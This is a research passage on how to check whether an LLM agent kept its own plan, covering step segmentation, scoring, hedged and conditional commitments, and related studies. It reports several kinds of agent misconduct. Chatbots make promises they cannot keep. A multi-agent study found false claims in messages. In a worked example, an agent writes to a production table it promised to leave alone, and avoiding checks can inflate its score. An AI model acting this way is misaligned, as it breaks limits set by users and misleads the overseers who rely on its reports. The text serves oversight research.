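With *p* at 0.9, a four-step list passes 66% of the time and an eight-step list 43%. Cutting each of the four steps in two therefore turns a likely pass into a likely failure, even though the agent did nothing differently. To keep the pass rate at 66% with eight steps, the program would need to recognise each step about 95% of the time. This effect probably explains part of the drop in plan-following that Oota and colleagues found as plans got longer.

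Smaller steps may be easier to recognise, which would offset some of this. Errors also tend to occur together. For example, if a trace doesn't log shell commands, the program will miss every step the agent carried out in the shell. If the program always recognised either all the steps or none, the pass rate would be 90% however many steps the plan had. The true rate for eight steps would then lie between 43% and 90%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

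*OpenComputer* (2026) gives an example of small errors adding up in tasks that use ordinary desktop software. A judge model agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but when the items were combined into one verdict per task, it agreed on only 95 of 120 tasks (79%). Checks written as code agreed with people on 97.3% of items and 113 of 120 tasks (94%).

Averaging avoids the steep fall, but the same behaviour can get different scores depending on how the plan is split. If an agent keeps two of a plan's three steps, it scores 67%. If someone splits one of the kept steps into four, the agent has kept five steps out of six and scores 83%. If someone instead splits the broken step into four, and the agent did none of the four, it has kept two out of six and scores 33%.

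This matters most when comparing agents. An agent that describes easy work in detail and hard work in one line would score better than an agent with the opposite habit, even if both did the same work.

One remedy is to give each commitment in the plan the same total weight, however many pieces it has:

*S* = (1 / *m*) · Σⱼ (1 / *n*ⱼ) · Σₖ *s*ⱼₖ

Here *m* is the number of commitments, *n*ⱼ is the number of pieces in commitment *j*, and *s*ⱼₖ is 1 if the agent kept piece *k* of that commitment and 0 if it didn't. In the three-step example, the score stays at 67% whichever way the plan is split, because the four pieces share the weight of one step.

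Using the formula still requires someone to decide what the *m* commitments are before dividing them. The formula also gives partial credit within a commitment, which suits limits poorly, as it does in TriQua's scoring. Reporting broken limits separately is better than averaging them with everything else.

### Where to stop cutting

A checker that splits a plan needs a rule for when to stop splitting. The table shows the results of applying four possible rules to "update the mapping file and rerun the import".

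| Rule: a step is … | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | Two steps if the agent makes one call for each; one if a single script does both; more if it edits the file several times | Nobody knows the number before the run |
| One observable change | Two: a changed file and a new import run | A step that only reads something produces no change |
| One possible point of failure | At least two, and possibly five or six | Almost any action can fail in several ways |
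| Whatever size the trace records | Two if the trace logs every command; one if it stores only changed files | The same plan gives different lists in different systems |

A program can count tool calls, but agents with different tools need different numbers of calls for the same work. An agent might edit the mapping file in one call, or open it, change three lines separately and open it again to check. The plan lists one update in either case. When the research agent plans to check every page of a list, the number of calls depends on the number of pages, which the agent may not know yet. The rule is more useful when the agent has a short list of fixed commands, as in the household tasks.

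Counting observable changes works better for the two actions in this sentence. The number of edits no longer matters, since the result is one changed file. But "check the import log" changes nothing outside the agent's own context, so applying this rule strictly would remove the first step of the import plan. A rerun that finds no new rows might also leave the data unchanged, even though the agent did what it said it would. Counting a new log entry or a returned result as a change would fix both cases, but then almost every tool call would count as a change, and counting changes would be nearly the same as counting calls.

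Splitting a plan by points of failure gives the most informative list, because each step corresponds to something that can go wrong. Without a limit, though, the splitting could go on indefinitely. The agent could open the wrong mapping file, change the wrong column, fail to save, start the wrong job, or start the right job and not wait for it to finish. The plan mentions none of these separately, so listing them would add commitments the agent never made, and each one would lower the chance of passing an all-or-nothing test.

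A rule based on the trace guarantees that somebody can check every step on the list. If the system stores only the files an agent changed, the trace can confirm the update but not the rerun. Merging the two actions into one step then hides this gap, and an agent that updated the file and stopped would pass because the only available evidence is consistent with the plan.

The prompt for rewriting plans already separates two commitments if the agent could keep one and break the other. The most workable rule for when to stop splitting also requires the plan to name both parts explicitly. Under this rule, the example has two steps, the update and the rerun. Saving the file isn't a step because the plan doesn't mention it. A commitment to check every page stays one step, and the agent keeps it only if it checks them all.

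A step that the trace can't show should stay on the list, marked as uncheckable, so the reader knows how much of the plan the score covers.

Under this rule, two lists of steps from the same plan can still differ, because people can disagree about what the words name. Comparing lists therefore requires a way to handle steps of unequal size. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), which compares human-written plans with model-written ones, uses a separate label for a step that only partly covers another.

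### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies scored the same agents' plans and traces both as a whole and against a fixed list of steps, then compared the results with human verdicts. *OpenComputer* comes close, since it gave the same 120 completed runs to people, a judge model and coded checks. But the judge and the coded checks both worked through a checklist and combined the items afterwards, so the study compared two ways of checking a list.

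A test for plans could use one judge model throughout and vary only what it receives:

- the whole plan and the whole trace;
- a list of steps written by a model before anyone opened the trace, with the whole trace;
- a list written by people, also with the whole trace;
- the list written by people, with the relevant part of the trace beside each step and the full record for each limit.

Comparing the first condition with the third would show whether splitting helps when the list is good. Comparing the second with the third would show how much a model's segmentation errors hurt the results. The fourth would test whether matching the evidence to each step helps with plans, since the results for fact-checking were mixed. Each condition should get the same number of model calls, because a judge that reads the trace six times has more chances to notice an error than one that reads it once.

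People who judge a plan from a list of steps will tend to agree with a checker that does the same, much as TriQua's fine-grained scores suited fine-grained human scores. One group of readers should therefore judge the whole plan without seeing a list, and a second group should mark which commitments the agent broke. The results should separate breaches that a method missed from breaches that it reported wrongly, since a user who wants to protect a production table cares far more about missed breaches.

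The sample would have to be larger than in the existing studies. Suppose one method is right 5 percentage points more often than the other, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the traces. By a standard calculation for paired comparisons, about 625 traces are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Those traces should include plans with conditions, hedges and limits. Both methods would probably do well on a plan like "go to the sink, clean the mug", so plans like that would show very little about which method is better.

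## Hedged intentions: which sentences commit the agent

In the import plan, the agent writes "I may need to contact the vendor." If the schema doesn't change and the agent never contacts the vendor, a checker has to decide whether the agent broke its plan. Whole-plan judging still requires this decision but leaves it to the judge model, whose answer may vary between runs.

An agent can mention the same action with different degrees of commitment. "I'll contact the vendor" states a firm intention, and "I'll probably contact the vendor" states a weaker one. "I may contact the vendor" leaves open whether the agent will do it. "I'll contact the vendor if needed" is firm, but the agent decides whether it's needed. "I can contact the vendor" describes an ability, and "one option is to contact the vendor" names a possibility the agent hasn't chosen.

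### Promises, intentions and optional steps

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle treated a promise as an utterance that counts as taking on an obligation to do something. "I'll contact the vendor" can therefore be a promise to a user who reads the plan, but "I may contact the vendor" can't, because the speaker takes on no obligation.

Many plans have no reader while the agent works, so they fit the idea of an intention better than that of a promise, which needs someone to receive it. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque modelled an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes that it has reached the goal or never can. In a looser version, the agent may also drop the goal once the reason for it is gone. If an agent wrote "I'll rerun the import" and then found that a colleague had already done so, it could drop the rerun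 and still have intended it. A checker can allow the same exception, provided the trace shows why the action became impossible or pointless.

A plan can use the grades of commitment already defined for technical standards. RFC 2119 (1997), which covers the wording of internet standards, defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MAY as truly optional. SHOULD permits ignoring an item for good reason in a particular case, but only after weighing the consequences. MUST NOT suits limits such as the one on the production table.

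The table applies these grades to the vendor step.

| Wording | Nearest grade | If the agent never contacts the vendor | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll contact the vendor" | MUST | Broken, unless contact became impossible or pointless | Kept |
| "I'll probably contact the vendor" | SHOULD | A departure, unless the trace gives a reason | Kept |
| "I'll contact the vendor if needed" | MUST, under a condition | Broken only if the need arose | Planned |
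| "I may contact the vendor" | MAY | Nothing broken | Planned as an option |
| "I can contact the vendor" | None | Nothing broken | Not planned by these words alone |
| "One option is to contact the vendor" | None | Nothing broken | Planned only if the agent later chose it |

The most defensible rule is to count "I'll probably" and anything firmer as a commitment, but not "I may" or anything weaker. An agent that writes "I'll probably" has said what it intends to do, so a missing action needs an explanation, while an agent that writes "I may" has not chosen to act.

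"Probably" is still hard to classify because it can express a forecast as well as a commitment. An agent that carries out eight of ten steps marked "probably" has predicted its own behaviour well, and neither of the two missing steps is clearly a breach. It is better to report steps marked "probably" separately from the firm ones.

The wording alone doesn't always determine the grade. If a user asks "Could you write to the vendor?", an agent that replies "I can contact the vendor" may well be accepting the request. People who write standards also choose "should" deliberately, but in a prediction like "the rerun should take about ten minutes", the word doesn't require the agent to do anything. A program that looked up each modal verb in a table would get both cases wrong.

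### Finding promises in chatbot replies

Tang and colleagues wrote detailed rules for deciding which sentences commit a chatbot. They wanted to find promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping, such as a promise to send a reminder when it runs only in response to the user's messages. So they looked for "future-directed" commitments, in which the chatbot would act after the current turn. A turn is everything the chatbot does from receiving a user's message to handing back control, including its tool calls.

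| Sentence in the reply | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "I'll let you know when the CI run finishes." | Counted |
| "Someone from our team will call you back today." | Counted, with a third party as the actor |
| "Once you send the file, I'll review it." | Extracted, but reported separately |
| "Want me to draft the reminder text?" | Extracted as an offer and reported separately |
| "I can help you set reminders." | Excluded as a statement of ability |
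| "You could set a phone reminder." | Excluded as a suggestion to the user |
| "Next, I'll read the config." | Excluded as narration within the turn |

The main figures exclude offers because an offer depends on the user's next message, and the chatbot will be running when that message arrives.

A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, applies these rules. It reads the user's message and the whole turn, but it is not given information about which tools the chatbot had or whether the chatbot could act later, and it is instructed not to guess. It should therefore extract "I'll remind you tomorrow" whether or not a scheduler exists. The model also lists the capabilities each promise needs, so that fixed rules can decide afterwards whether the chatbot could keep it.

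This separation is worth copying for plans, except that the model shouldn't see the tool calls made during the turn until the list is finished. In the original method, seeing those calls helps the model recognise "let me check that" as narration, but in plan checking they are the trace.

Two people labelled 300 replies from four small open-weight models. Each person labelled 200 replies, and both labelled 100 of them, which gives 400 labels. The extraction model agreed with the people as follows:

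- For whole replies, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.69, the 94% and 69% given earlier.
- For the commitments themselves, F1 was 0.67, counting a match when the two pieces of text overlapped substantially. It ranged from 0.56 on replies by Qwen3.5 9B to 0.80 on those by Llama 3.1 8B.

The two people agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.94) when choosing one label for each whole reply, such as an empty promise, an honest refusal or a completed task. This figure doesn't measure how well people agree on which sentences commit the speaker, because two people can both call a reply an empty promise while marking different sentences in it.

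### Why the agreement with an older label was 0.10

Tang and colleagues also compared the model's labels with those in DailyDialog, a 2017 collection of everyday conversations in which annotators had marked "commissive" utterances. On 300 utterances, half of them marked commissive, the model's precision was 0.67, its recall 0.20 and its κ only 0.10.

The κ follows from the other two figures. A recall of 0.20 means that the model flagged 30 of the 150 commissive utterances. A precision of 0.67 means that it flagged about 45 in all, so 15 were outside that class. Model and label then agreed on 165 of 300 utterances, or 55%. Chance alone would give 50%, and

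κ = (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining an offer, and actions inside the conversation. "Yes, I'd love some tea" would plausibly count there, but it doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything later. The low κ is therefore only weak evidence against the model. It does show that developers of a plan checker would need to check how annotators used the word "commitment" before training or testing on an existing dataset.

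### What happens to these rules on a plan

If the agent does all the import work before it hands back control, every sentence of the import plan is narration within the turn, and the rules would return an empty list. The rules exclude most of what a plan contains, so the 0.94 and 0.69 figures don't carry over to plans.

A second test shows how much the figures depend on the kind of text. Tang and colleagues ran the same extraction on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, whose assistants had no tools. A person checked 49 replies in which the model had detected empty promises and confirmed seven (14.3%). Most of the false detections were promises in a story or email that the user had requested, or narration of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. Some were sentences that the model's instructions told it to exclude. A plan checker should detect the narration, but detecting a promise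 in a story would still be an error.

The rules also don't cover hedges such as "I may" or "I'll probably", which appear in neither the examples of sentences to include nor the examples to exclude. The model does record its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a sentence is a genuine commitment. But "I'll probably contact the vendor" might get 0.6 because the intention is weak, and a garbled but firm sentence might get the same score because it is hard to read. A plan record needs one field for how strongly the agent is committed and another for how unsure the model is of its reading.

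### How well people agree

People can agree on what counts as a commitment, but they need guidance on the hard cases. In *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, Lampert, Dale and Paris had three annotators mark sentences in workplace email from Enron. With short definitions like those in earlier work, their agreement on commitments (κ) was 0.54. With explicit guidance on conditional and indirect wording, it was 0.74 on a new set of sentences. It rose to 0.78 when they marked whole messages, partly because they no longer had to decide which of two sentences contained the commitment.

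Lampert and colleagues suggest asking whether the action would belong on the responsible person's task list or calendar, a test they call useful but not conclusive. It distinguishes "I'll contact the vendor" from "I can contact the vendor" quite well. It fails on limits, since nobody puts "leave the production table alone" on a task list, and for that reason the researchers count requests not to act as real requests. Their annotators were also reluctant to mark instructions for unlikely events, such as what to do in a fire. A plan checker should mark them, because an unlikely condition can still come true during the run.

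For *Ebisu*, a benchmark on Japanese financial language, Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 94 company answers to investors' questions on a five-point scale instead of giving each a yes-or-no label. A firm promise scores +2, a qualified one +1, a hedged or neutral answer 0, and a refusal −1 or −2 depending on its strength. Only clear, explicit and definitive answers could get +2 or −2. The experts agreed closely (κ = 0.88), so people can apply a graded scale consistently. However, the researchers had removed exchanges that had several parts or needed wider context, and a sentence like the one about the vendor would need that context. The 22 language models they tested did poorly, often mistaking refusals for neutral or hedged answers. Some of that difficulty is specific to Japanese, which often expresses negation and hedging at the end of the sentence.

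The distinction between +1 and 0 is close to the one between "I'll probably" and "I may". It is encouraging that two trained readers used it, but nobody has shown that readers can draw it as reliably in agents' plans.

### Three ways to record "I may need to contact the vendor"

A checker could drop the hedged vendor step, keep it at reduced weight or record it as a permission. Suppose the schema did not change, and the agent kept the three firm steps that still applied: it read the log, the row counts matched, and it left the production table alone. The table shows the agent's score with and without a message to the vendor. For comparison, the first row treats the vendor step as firm.

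| Policy | No message to the vendor | Message to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as firm | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Drop | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%), plus one unplanned action |
| Half weight | 3 of 3.5 (86%) | 3.5 of 3.5 (100%) |
| Permission | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%), with no unplanned action |

Dropping the step is simple, and it never penalises an agent for leaving a step optional. But the message to the vendor then looks unplanned, which lowers the agent's score under any method that penalises actions outside the plan, as one of DeepEval's modes does.

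Dropping hedged sentences can also make a limit too strict. Suppose the agent had added, "I may need to write to the production table if the staging copy is broken." Without that sentence, the list keeps the limit on production but loses the exception. An agent that wrote to production because the staging copy was broken would then appear to have committed a serious breach.

Giving "may" steps reduced weight can give the same score to an agent that skips optional steps and one that breaks a commitment. Suppose a plan has three firm steps and four "may" steps, each worth a quarter of a firm one. An agent that keeps the firm steps and uses none of the options scores 3 out of 4, or 75%, even though it did nothing its plan ruled out. An agent that breaks one step of a plan with four firm steps also scores 75%.

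The weights would need a basis. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of model confidence, uses a judge model to estimate from a sentence's hedging words how likely the statement is to be true. The judge ranked the phrases sensibly, giving higher numbers to ones like "almost certain" than to "unlikely". But the test used factual statements, so a score of 70 out of 100 for "probably" would not show how often an agent does what it says it will probably do.

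A model asked to estimate that frequency directly might trust the words too much. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 people played a repeated game in which they could talk to an agent before each choice to cooperate or defect. Eight language models then predicted the choices. When players announced a move they had not yet made in that game, the models estimated a 69% chance, on average, that they would keep their word, but the players did so only 40% of the time. The models were fairly small and ran without reasoning, and the speakers were people with a motive to mislead, so the gap may be a different size for agents' plans.

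Recording a permission avoids the need for a weight. In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, P stands for "permitted" and O for "obligatory":

P(*a*) = ¬O(¬*a*)

An action *a* is permitted if the agent has no duty to refrain from it. A permission creates no duty to act, so the agent violates no commitment if it doesn't message the vendor. This definition also permits restarting a database connection, which the plan never mentioned or ruled out. Recording the permission to message the vendor preserves the fact that the agent announced this action in advance, unlike the restart.

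An agent can't authorise itself to do something by writing that it "may" do it. If its plan says it may message a vendor but the operator bans contact with outside companies, the message breaks the operator's rule even though the plan covers it. The plan also doesn't cover every action that resembles the announced one, such as sending the vendor a copy of the customer database.

Of the three policies, permission is the best default for "I may contact the vendor". The import plan's "I may need to" is slightly stronger, because "may" applies to the need. It can mean that the agent will write to the vendor if necessary, which would make it a firm step with a condition. Under that reading, an agent that concludes "only the vendor can fix this" and then stops has departed from its plan. The checker should record a permission, keep the original words and flag for a person to read any case where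 the agent finds the need but doesn't act.

A report on the run can then list unused permissions separately from kept and broken steps. Leaving unused permissions out of the score rewards an agent for hedging everything, so the report needs to show the score next to the number of firm commitments.

### Detecting the hedge

All of this depends on detecting the hedge. Earlier research on hedge detection mostly covers writers' uncertainty about whether something is true. A 2010 shared task has separate categories for unknown facts, beliefs and conditions, and *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to label hedges in models' explanations. "The blocks may fall" belongs in the category for unknown facts, because someone could find out whether it is true. "I may contact the vendor" has the same grammatical form, but the agent decides whether it will come true.

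Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, reported a new top score on that task's Wikipedia text with a model that uses both words and parts of speech. They also point out that a hedge phrase doesn't always signal uncertainty, since its meaning depends on context. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that hedge words are usually a reliable sign of uncertainty, but that success in detecting them depends heavily on the subject area. A detector that scores well on encyclopedia articles may therefore do much worse on plans, where "if needed" and "may want to" matter more than "some believe".

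A language model can detect hedges when given a suitable prompt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting the hedge phrase without any of the sentence's subject matter, so that the phrase would fit any other sentence. For plans, this would reduce "I may need to contact the vendor" to "may need to". A fixed table could then assign the grade, and people could correct the table without changing the prompt. The prompt's examples, such as "highly likely" and "doubt that", concern facts, so a version for plans would need new ones.

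Filtering can also remove hedged steps before any model looks for them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich selected passages from agents' ordinary messages if they contained a numbered list or a phrase such as "I'll", "let me" or "next". A message whose only intention was "I may need to contact the vendor" could fail this filter. Much of the text that passed was not a plan. Only 27.4% of all the passages they examined, which included the agents' logged thinking, yielded a planned step.

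None of these studies measured how often a program finds the hedges in an agent's plan, or how often it assigns them the right strength.

### Whether hedges predict what agents do

No study cited here compares how often agents carry out firm steps with how often they carry out "may" steps. If the rates were 95% and 30%, the wording would be a good guide to which steps an agent will carry out. If both were 70%, the wording would not help a reader predict this, though "may" would still create no duty.

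Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched planned steps with logged actions in thousands of sessions, so their data could allow a comparison of firm and hedged wording, but their figure of 27.7% for abandoned steps covers all wordings together. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between agents that ran competing businesses in a simulation. The agents carried out 31.5% of the commitments in ordinary emails and 56.9% of those in emails the study classed as misaligned, most of which contained false factual claims. Even stated commitments were a poor guide to action in that setting. However, the emails were messages to trading partners rather than plans, and the results do not separate firm wording from hedged.

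Hedges in factual answers weakly predict errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A score based on the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If plans followed the same pattern, agents would drop hedged steps more often than firm ones, but most dropped steps would still be firm. This is only an analogy, because an agent can make "I'll rerun the import" true by rerunning it, but can't change whether a factual answer is true.

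Among people, weaker wording seems to go with weaker follow-through. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examined what contestants on a television game show said before choosing whether to cooperate for high stakes. Those who only implied that they would cooperate, or said so conditionally, were less likely to do it. The proposed explanation is that people who plan to defect prefer words they can later defend as true. An AI agent may instead hedge because it hasn't yet read the log, so its hedges could predict its behaviour better or worse than people's do.

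A direct test would group planned actions by their wording before anyone read the traces, then count how often the agent carried out the actions in each group. It would also count similar actions that the agent could have taken but never mentioned. If the agent took "may" actions no more often than unmentioned ones, the word "may" would not help predict what it was going to do. With about 62 actions in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 90% and 70% at the 5% significance level. It would need more if many of the actions came from the same runs. The test would also have to record whether the need arose, since an agent that never contacts the vendor because it found a full explanation in the log has used "may need to" correctly.

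## Conditional and repeated steps

"If the schema changed, I'll update the mapping file" contains no hedge, but it commits the agent to an update only if the schema changed. A program that splits the sentence at the comma gets two items, "the schema changed" and "the agent updates the mapping file". The agent never claimed the first, and the second omits the condition. Dropping the "if" clause, as the main-verb rule did, also turns the step into an unconditional promise.

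### When a conditional step is due

The formal treatment comes from the same research on promises between software agents as most fields in the step record. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as

C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

The debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the condition *p* under the norms of the group *G*, which also settles disputes. In the import plan, the debtor is the agent, the creditor is the user, and *p* could be "the mapping file fits the new schema". This form has no slot for a trigger, so a conditional duty comes from a separate policy, such as "when someone asks for *p*, create a commitment to *p*".

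Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, put the trigger inside the commitment. C(*r*, *u*) means that the debtor is committed to bringing about *u* if *r* holds. Once *r* does hold, the debtor owes *u* outright:

C(*r*, *u*) ∧ *r* → C(true, *u*)

Bringing about *u* discharges the commitment. An unconditional step, such as checking the import log, is a commitment whose trigger is always true.

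If a conditional step is written as an ordinary implication, *r* → *u*, and checked against the finished run, it counts as kept whenever *r* is false, whatever the agent did. Suppose the schema did not change and an agent does nothing at all. It broke two steps, because it hasn't checked the log and the row counts still differ, and it kept the limit on the production table by default. The implication also counts the update and the rerun as kept, so the agent scores three out of five, or 60%. Leaving out those two steps, which never came due, gives one out of three, or 33%. Under the implication, each additional conditional step whose condition stayed false would raise the idle agent's score.

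### Four verdicts

A checker therefore needs more than "kept" and "broken":

- **Kept:** the trigger held, and the trace shows that the agent did what the step required.
- **Broken:** the trigger held, and the trace shows that the agent didn't do it.
- **Not triggered:** the trace shows that the trigger never held. This is the "not due" entry in the record for each step.
- **Cannot tell:** the trace doesn't settle whether the trigger held, or whether the agent acted once it did.

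An agent that hasn't yet done a triggered action may still do it, so a checker can't mark the action "broken" until the run ends or a stated deadline passes. A checker can mark a limit "broken" as soon as the agent makes one forbidden write, but it can't mark the limit "kept" until the run ends or the limit stops applying.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses a life cycle with similar states. A commitment is conditional until its trigger holds, then detached. It can end as satisfied, violated, expired or terminated. "Expired" covers commitments whose triggers can no longer occur. The life cycle has no state for "cannot tell" because it describes the commitment itself, not what an observer can establish about it.

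Here are three runs of the import plan. We assume the import writes to a staging copy, so rerunning it doesn't touch the production table.

- **Renamed column:** the log shows that a source column has a new name. The agent edits the mapping file, reruns the import and gets matching row counts.
- **Expired password:** the log shows that a vendor password has expired, and a query shows that the schema is unchanged. The agent writes to the vendor and stops. The row counts still differ.
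- **Log never opened:** the agent looks at neither the log nor the schema. Before any test has run, it copies the missing rows straight into the production table, and the row counts then match.

| Step | Renamed column | Expired password | Log never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the import log | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Update the mapping file | Kept | Not triggered | Cannot tell |
| Rerun the import | Kept | Not triggered | Cannot tell |
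| Contact the vendor (a permission) | Not triggered | Used | Cannot tell |
| Row counts match | Kept | Broken or not triggered | Kept |
| Leave the production table alone | Kept | Kept | Broken |

There are two entries under "Expired password" because "then" in the plan can be read two ways. The agent broke the step if it applies after either branch, but was never required to do it if it applies only after a rerun. "Cannot tell" would be the wrong label, because a more detailed trace wouldn't show which reading is right.

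In the run where the agent never opened the log, it kept one of the three steps with a clear verdict. If the schema had changed, the agent also broke the update and rerun steps, and so kept one of five. Its score should therefore be reported as a range from 20% to 33%. A checker that silently leaves out the "cannot tell" steps reports 33%, which favours an agent that avoided checking whether the schema had changed.

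An agent may also act even though the trigger was false, for example by editing the mapping file when the schema had not changed. The step still counts as "not triggered", and the edit counts as an action outside the plan.

### What was true and what the agent noticed

"If the schema changed" can refer to a fact about the source or to something the agent found out. The two usually agree, but suppose the agent prints the source schema and overlooks a renamed column in the output. It then writes "schema unchanged" and messages the vendor.

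| The trigger is … | Update and rerun | Message to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The schema changed | Broken | Outside the permission |
| The agent noticed that the schema changed | Not triggered | Within the permission |

Singh argued in 1999 that commitments should be judged by the state of the world, not by what any agent believes, unless the commitment itself refers to someone's state of mind. For example, committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. The exception fits steps like "contact the vendor if needed", where the agent left the judgement to itself, but not steps with a factual condition like "if the schema changed".

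By default, it is better to judge a condition by the facts than by what the agent noticed, because the latter would excuse any agent that doesn't look. But an agent can't act on information it never had. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) points out that agents which observe different things have trouble staying in agreement about their commitments. The same can happen between an agent and its checker, for example if the checker has a notice from the vendor that never reached the agent.

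It therefore makes sense to record when the trigger came true, when evidence of it first appeared in a tool result, and when the agent first mentioned it. If the agent had the evidence, the step counts as broken, with a note on whether the agent overlooked the trigger or recognised it and did nothing, because the two faults have different remedies. If the agent looked in a sensible place and found nothing, and only outside evidence shows the change, the case is little evidence of whether the agent follows its plans. It is best to list such cases separately and leave them out of the score.

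### How existing systems represent branches

Several systems turn written procedures into branches that a program can execute. They are built to run procedures rather than to check agents afterwards, but they also have to identify each condition and which steps depend on it.

Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, add a few keywords to plans written in ordinary language:

- IF: a model splits the step into a condition and an instruction. During the run, a model judges the condition from what has happened so far. RunAgent then carries out the instruction or moves on to the next step.
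- GOTO: RunAgent jumps to a numbered step. An IF step can contain a GOTO, which makes a conditional jump or a loop.
- FORALL: a model extracts a list of items and a task, and RunAgent carries out the task once for each item.

The IF form has no slot for "else". One way to write the import plan in it, leaving out the limit, is:

1. Check the import log.
2. IF the source schema changed, go to step 5.
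3. Contact the vendor if needed.
4. GOTO step 7.
5. Update the mapping file.
6. Rerun the import.
7. Compare the row counts.

Steps 5 and 6 look unconditional when read on their own, because their trigger is now in the jumps. A checker has to follow the jumps and copy the trigger back into each step. In the printed examples, neither an IF step with a false condition nor a step skipped by a GOTO leaves any output in the trace. Unless the trace also stores the result of each condition, a missing output could have either cause.

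*PADME* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to convert free text into a decision graph before the run starts. The model removes text that doesn't call for action, splits the rest into segments, draws a small graph for each segment and merges the graphs. Most nodes are steps, and "Decision" nodes determine which branch to follow during the run. In one example, a factory tests a finished spindle, and a Decision node sends it to maintenance if the test fails. "Otherwise" is easy to represent as another edge out of the same node. But the graph can't contain cycles, so it can't represent "rerun the import until the counts match" as a loop.

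*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs in which each edge has either an IF condition or ALWAYS, meaning the next action always follows. People write these procedures by hand and can use labels to jump back to earlier steps and create loops. If the conditions on several IF edges from one node are true at once, the agent follows all of them. To express "otherwise", the writer therefore has to spell out the opposite condition, or both branches could run.

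*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) keeps the procedure as indented text with "if" and "else" lines rather than drawing it as a graph. A model chooses the next step using this text and a record of earlier actions.

*Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* extracts conditional steps with older, rule-based methods. It uses a parser to find sentences in which "if" or "when" introduces a condition, and treats the rest of the sentence as the effect. The parser must not treat "check if the light is blinking" as conditional, because "if" means "whether" there. Further rules determine which of the following sentences belong to the same branch.

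| Source | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* | Finding conditional sentences | Precision 96%, recall about 86% |
| | Separating condition from effect | About 78% correct |
| | Finding where the branch ends | 86% correct |
| | Telling nested conditions from parallel ones | About 85% correct |
| Kulkarni | Choosing the next step in a procedure written by hand | 56.5% with GPT-3.5, 97.8% with GPT-4o-mini |
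| Ye and colleagues | Taking the right path through a procedure refined by hand | 99.8% with GPT-4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Right final answer to calendar problems | 81.1% with GPT-4o |
| Garg and colleagues | Share of a business procedure completed before the first mismatch | 0.71 with GPT-4 |

Only the 2018 support-document study measured extraction accuracy. Its rules found most conditions but split more than a fifth of the sentences wrongly, mostly because of parsing errors in complex sentences. A current language model would probably do better, but none of the newer studies reports how often its model parses a condition correctly.

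RunAgent's result is weak evidence on this point, because the calendar plan printed with the study contains none of the three keywords. GPT-4o got only 46.9% of the calendar problems right when it followed the same plans without RunAgent, so the system clearly helped, but the gain may have come entirely from executing and checking one step at a time.

Garg and colleagues report only the results of whole runs, to keep the comparison fair to systems that have no separate structuring stage. They argue that these results also reflect the graph's quality, since any structural error will make execution fail. That doesn't hold for errors in a branch the run never enters. If the graph attaches the vendor step to the wrong condition, a run in which the schema changed may still succeed without error. A test of extraction therefore has to check every branch, including those the run didn't take.

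The 99.8% figure comes from 5,000 runs, of which nine failed, six of them because the agent took a wrong branch. It shows that a model can follow clear conditions very reliably, but Ye and colleagues had reworded the procedures until their agent followed them, and the procedures contained no loops.

In one procedure, the condition "if the line is operational" came after a tool call that returned a "connection status". Changing the condition to "if the connection status is 'operational'", along with a few similar edits, raised the share of correct runs from 84% to 98%. A plan checker shouldn't reword the agent's trigger, but it can use the field for what would settle the step to name the observation that decides whether the trigger is met. For the mapping file, that observation could be a comparison of last night's schema with the previous one.

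### "Otherwise", "unless" and nested conditions

The word "otherwise" gives the second step the opposite trigger and also links it to the first. A firm version of the plan might read, "If the schema changed, I'll update the mapping file; otherwise I'll contact the vendor." If the agent does neither and the trace doesn't show whether the schema changed, a checker that judges each step separately will mark both "cannot tell". But one of the two triggers must have held, so the agent broke one of the steps. The list should keep the link between the branches so that a checker can work this out.

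"Unless" means "if not", and extracting the condition can lose the "not". In an example from *Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents*, an instruction to fix the problem keeping a node offline begins "Unless both nodes in the I/O group are online". The extracted condition is "both nodes in the I/O group are online", so the instruction would apply when both nodes are online and not when one is offline. The same error in a plan would turn "unless the tests fail, I'll write to the production table" into a promise to write to it when they fail.

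A nested condition applies only when another condition holds. If the agent adds "if the update fails, I'll restore the old file" to the schema branch, the restore step is due only if the schema changed and the update failed. Under Singh's rule for such cases, a pharmacy that promises medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription is committed to deliver on payment alone once it has seen the prescription. The list should therefore store the full trigger, and the checker can tick off each part as it finds confirmation in the trace.

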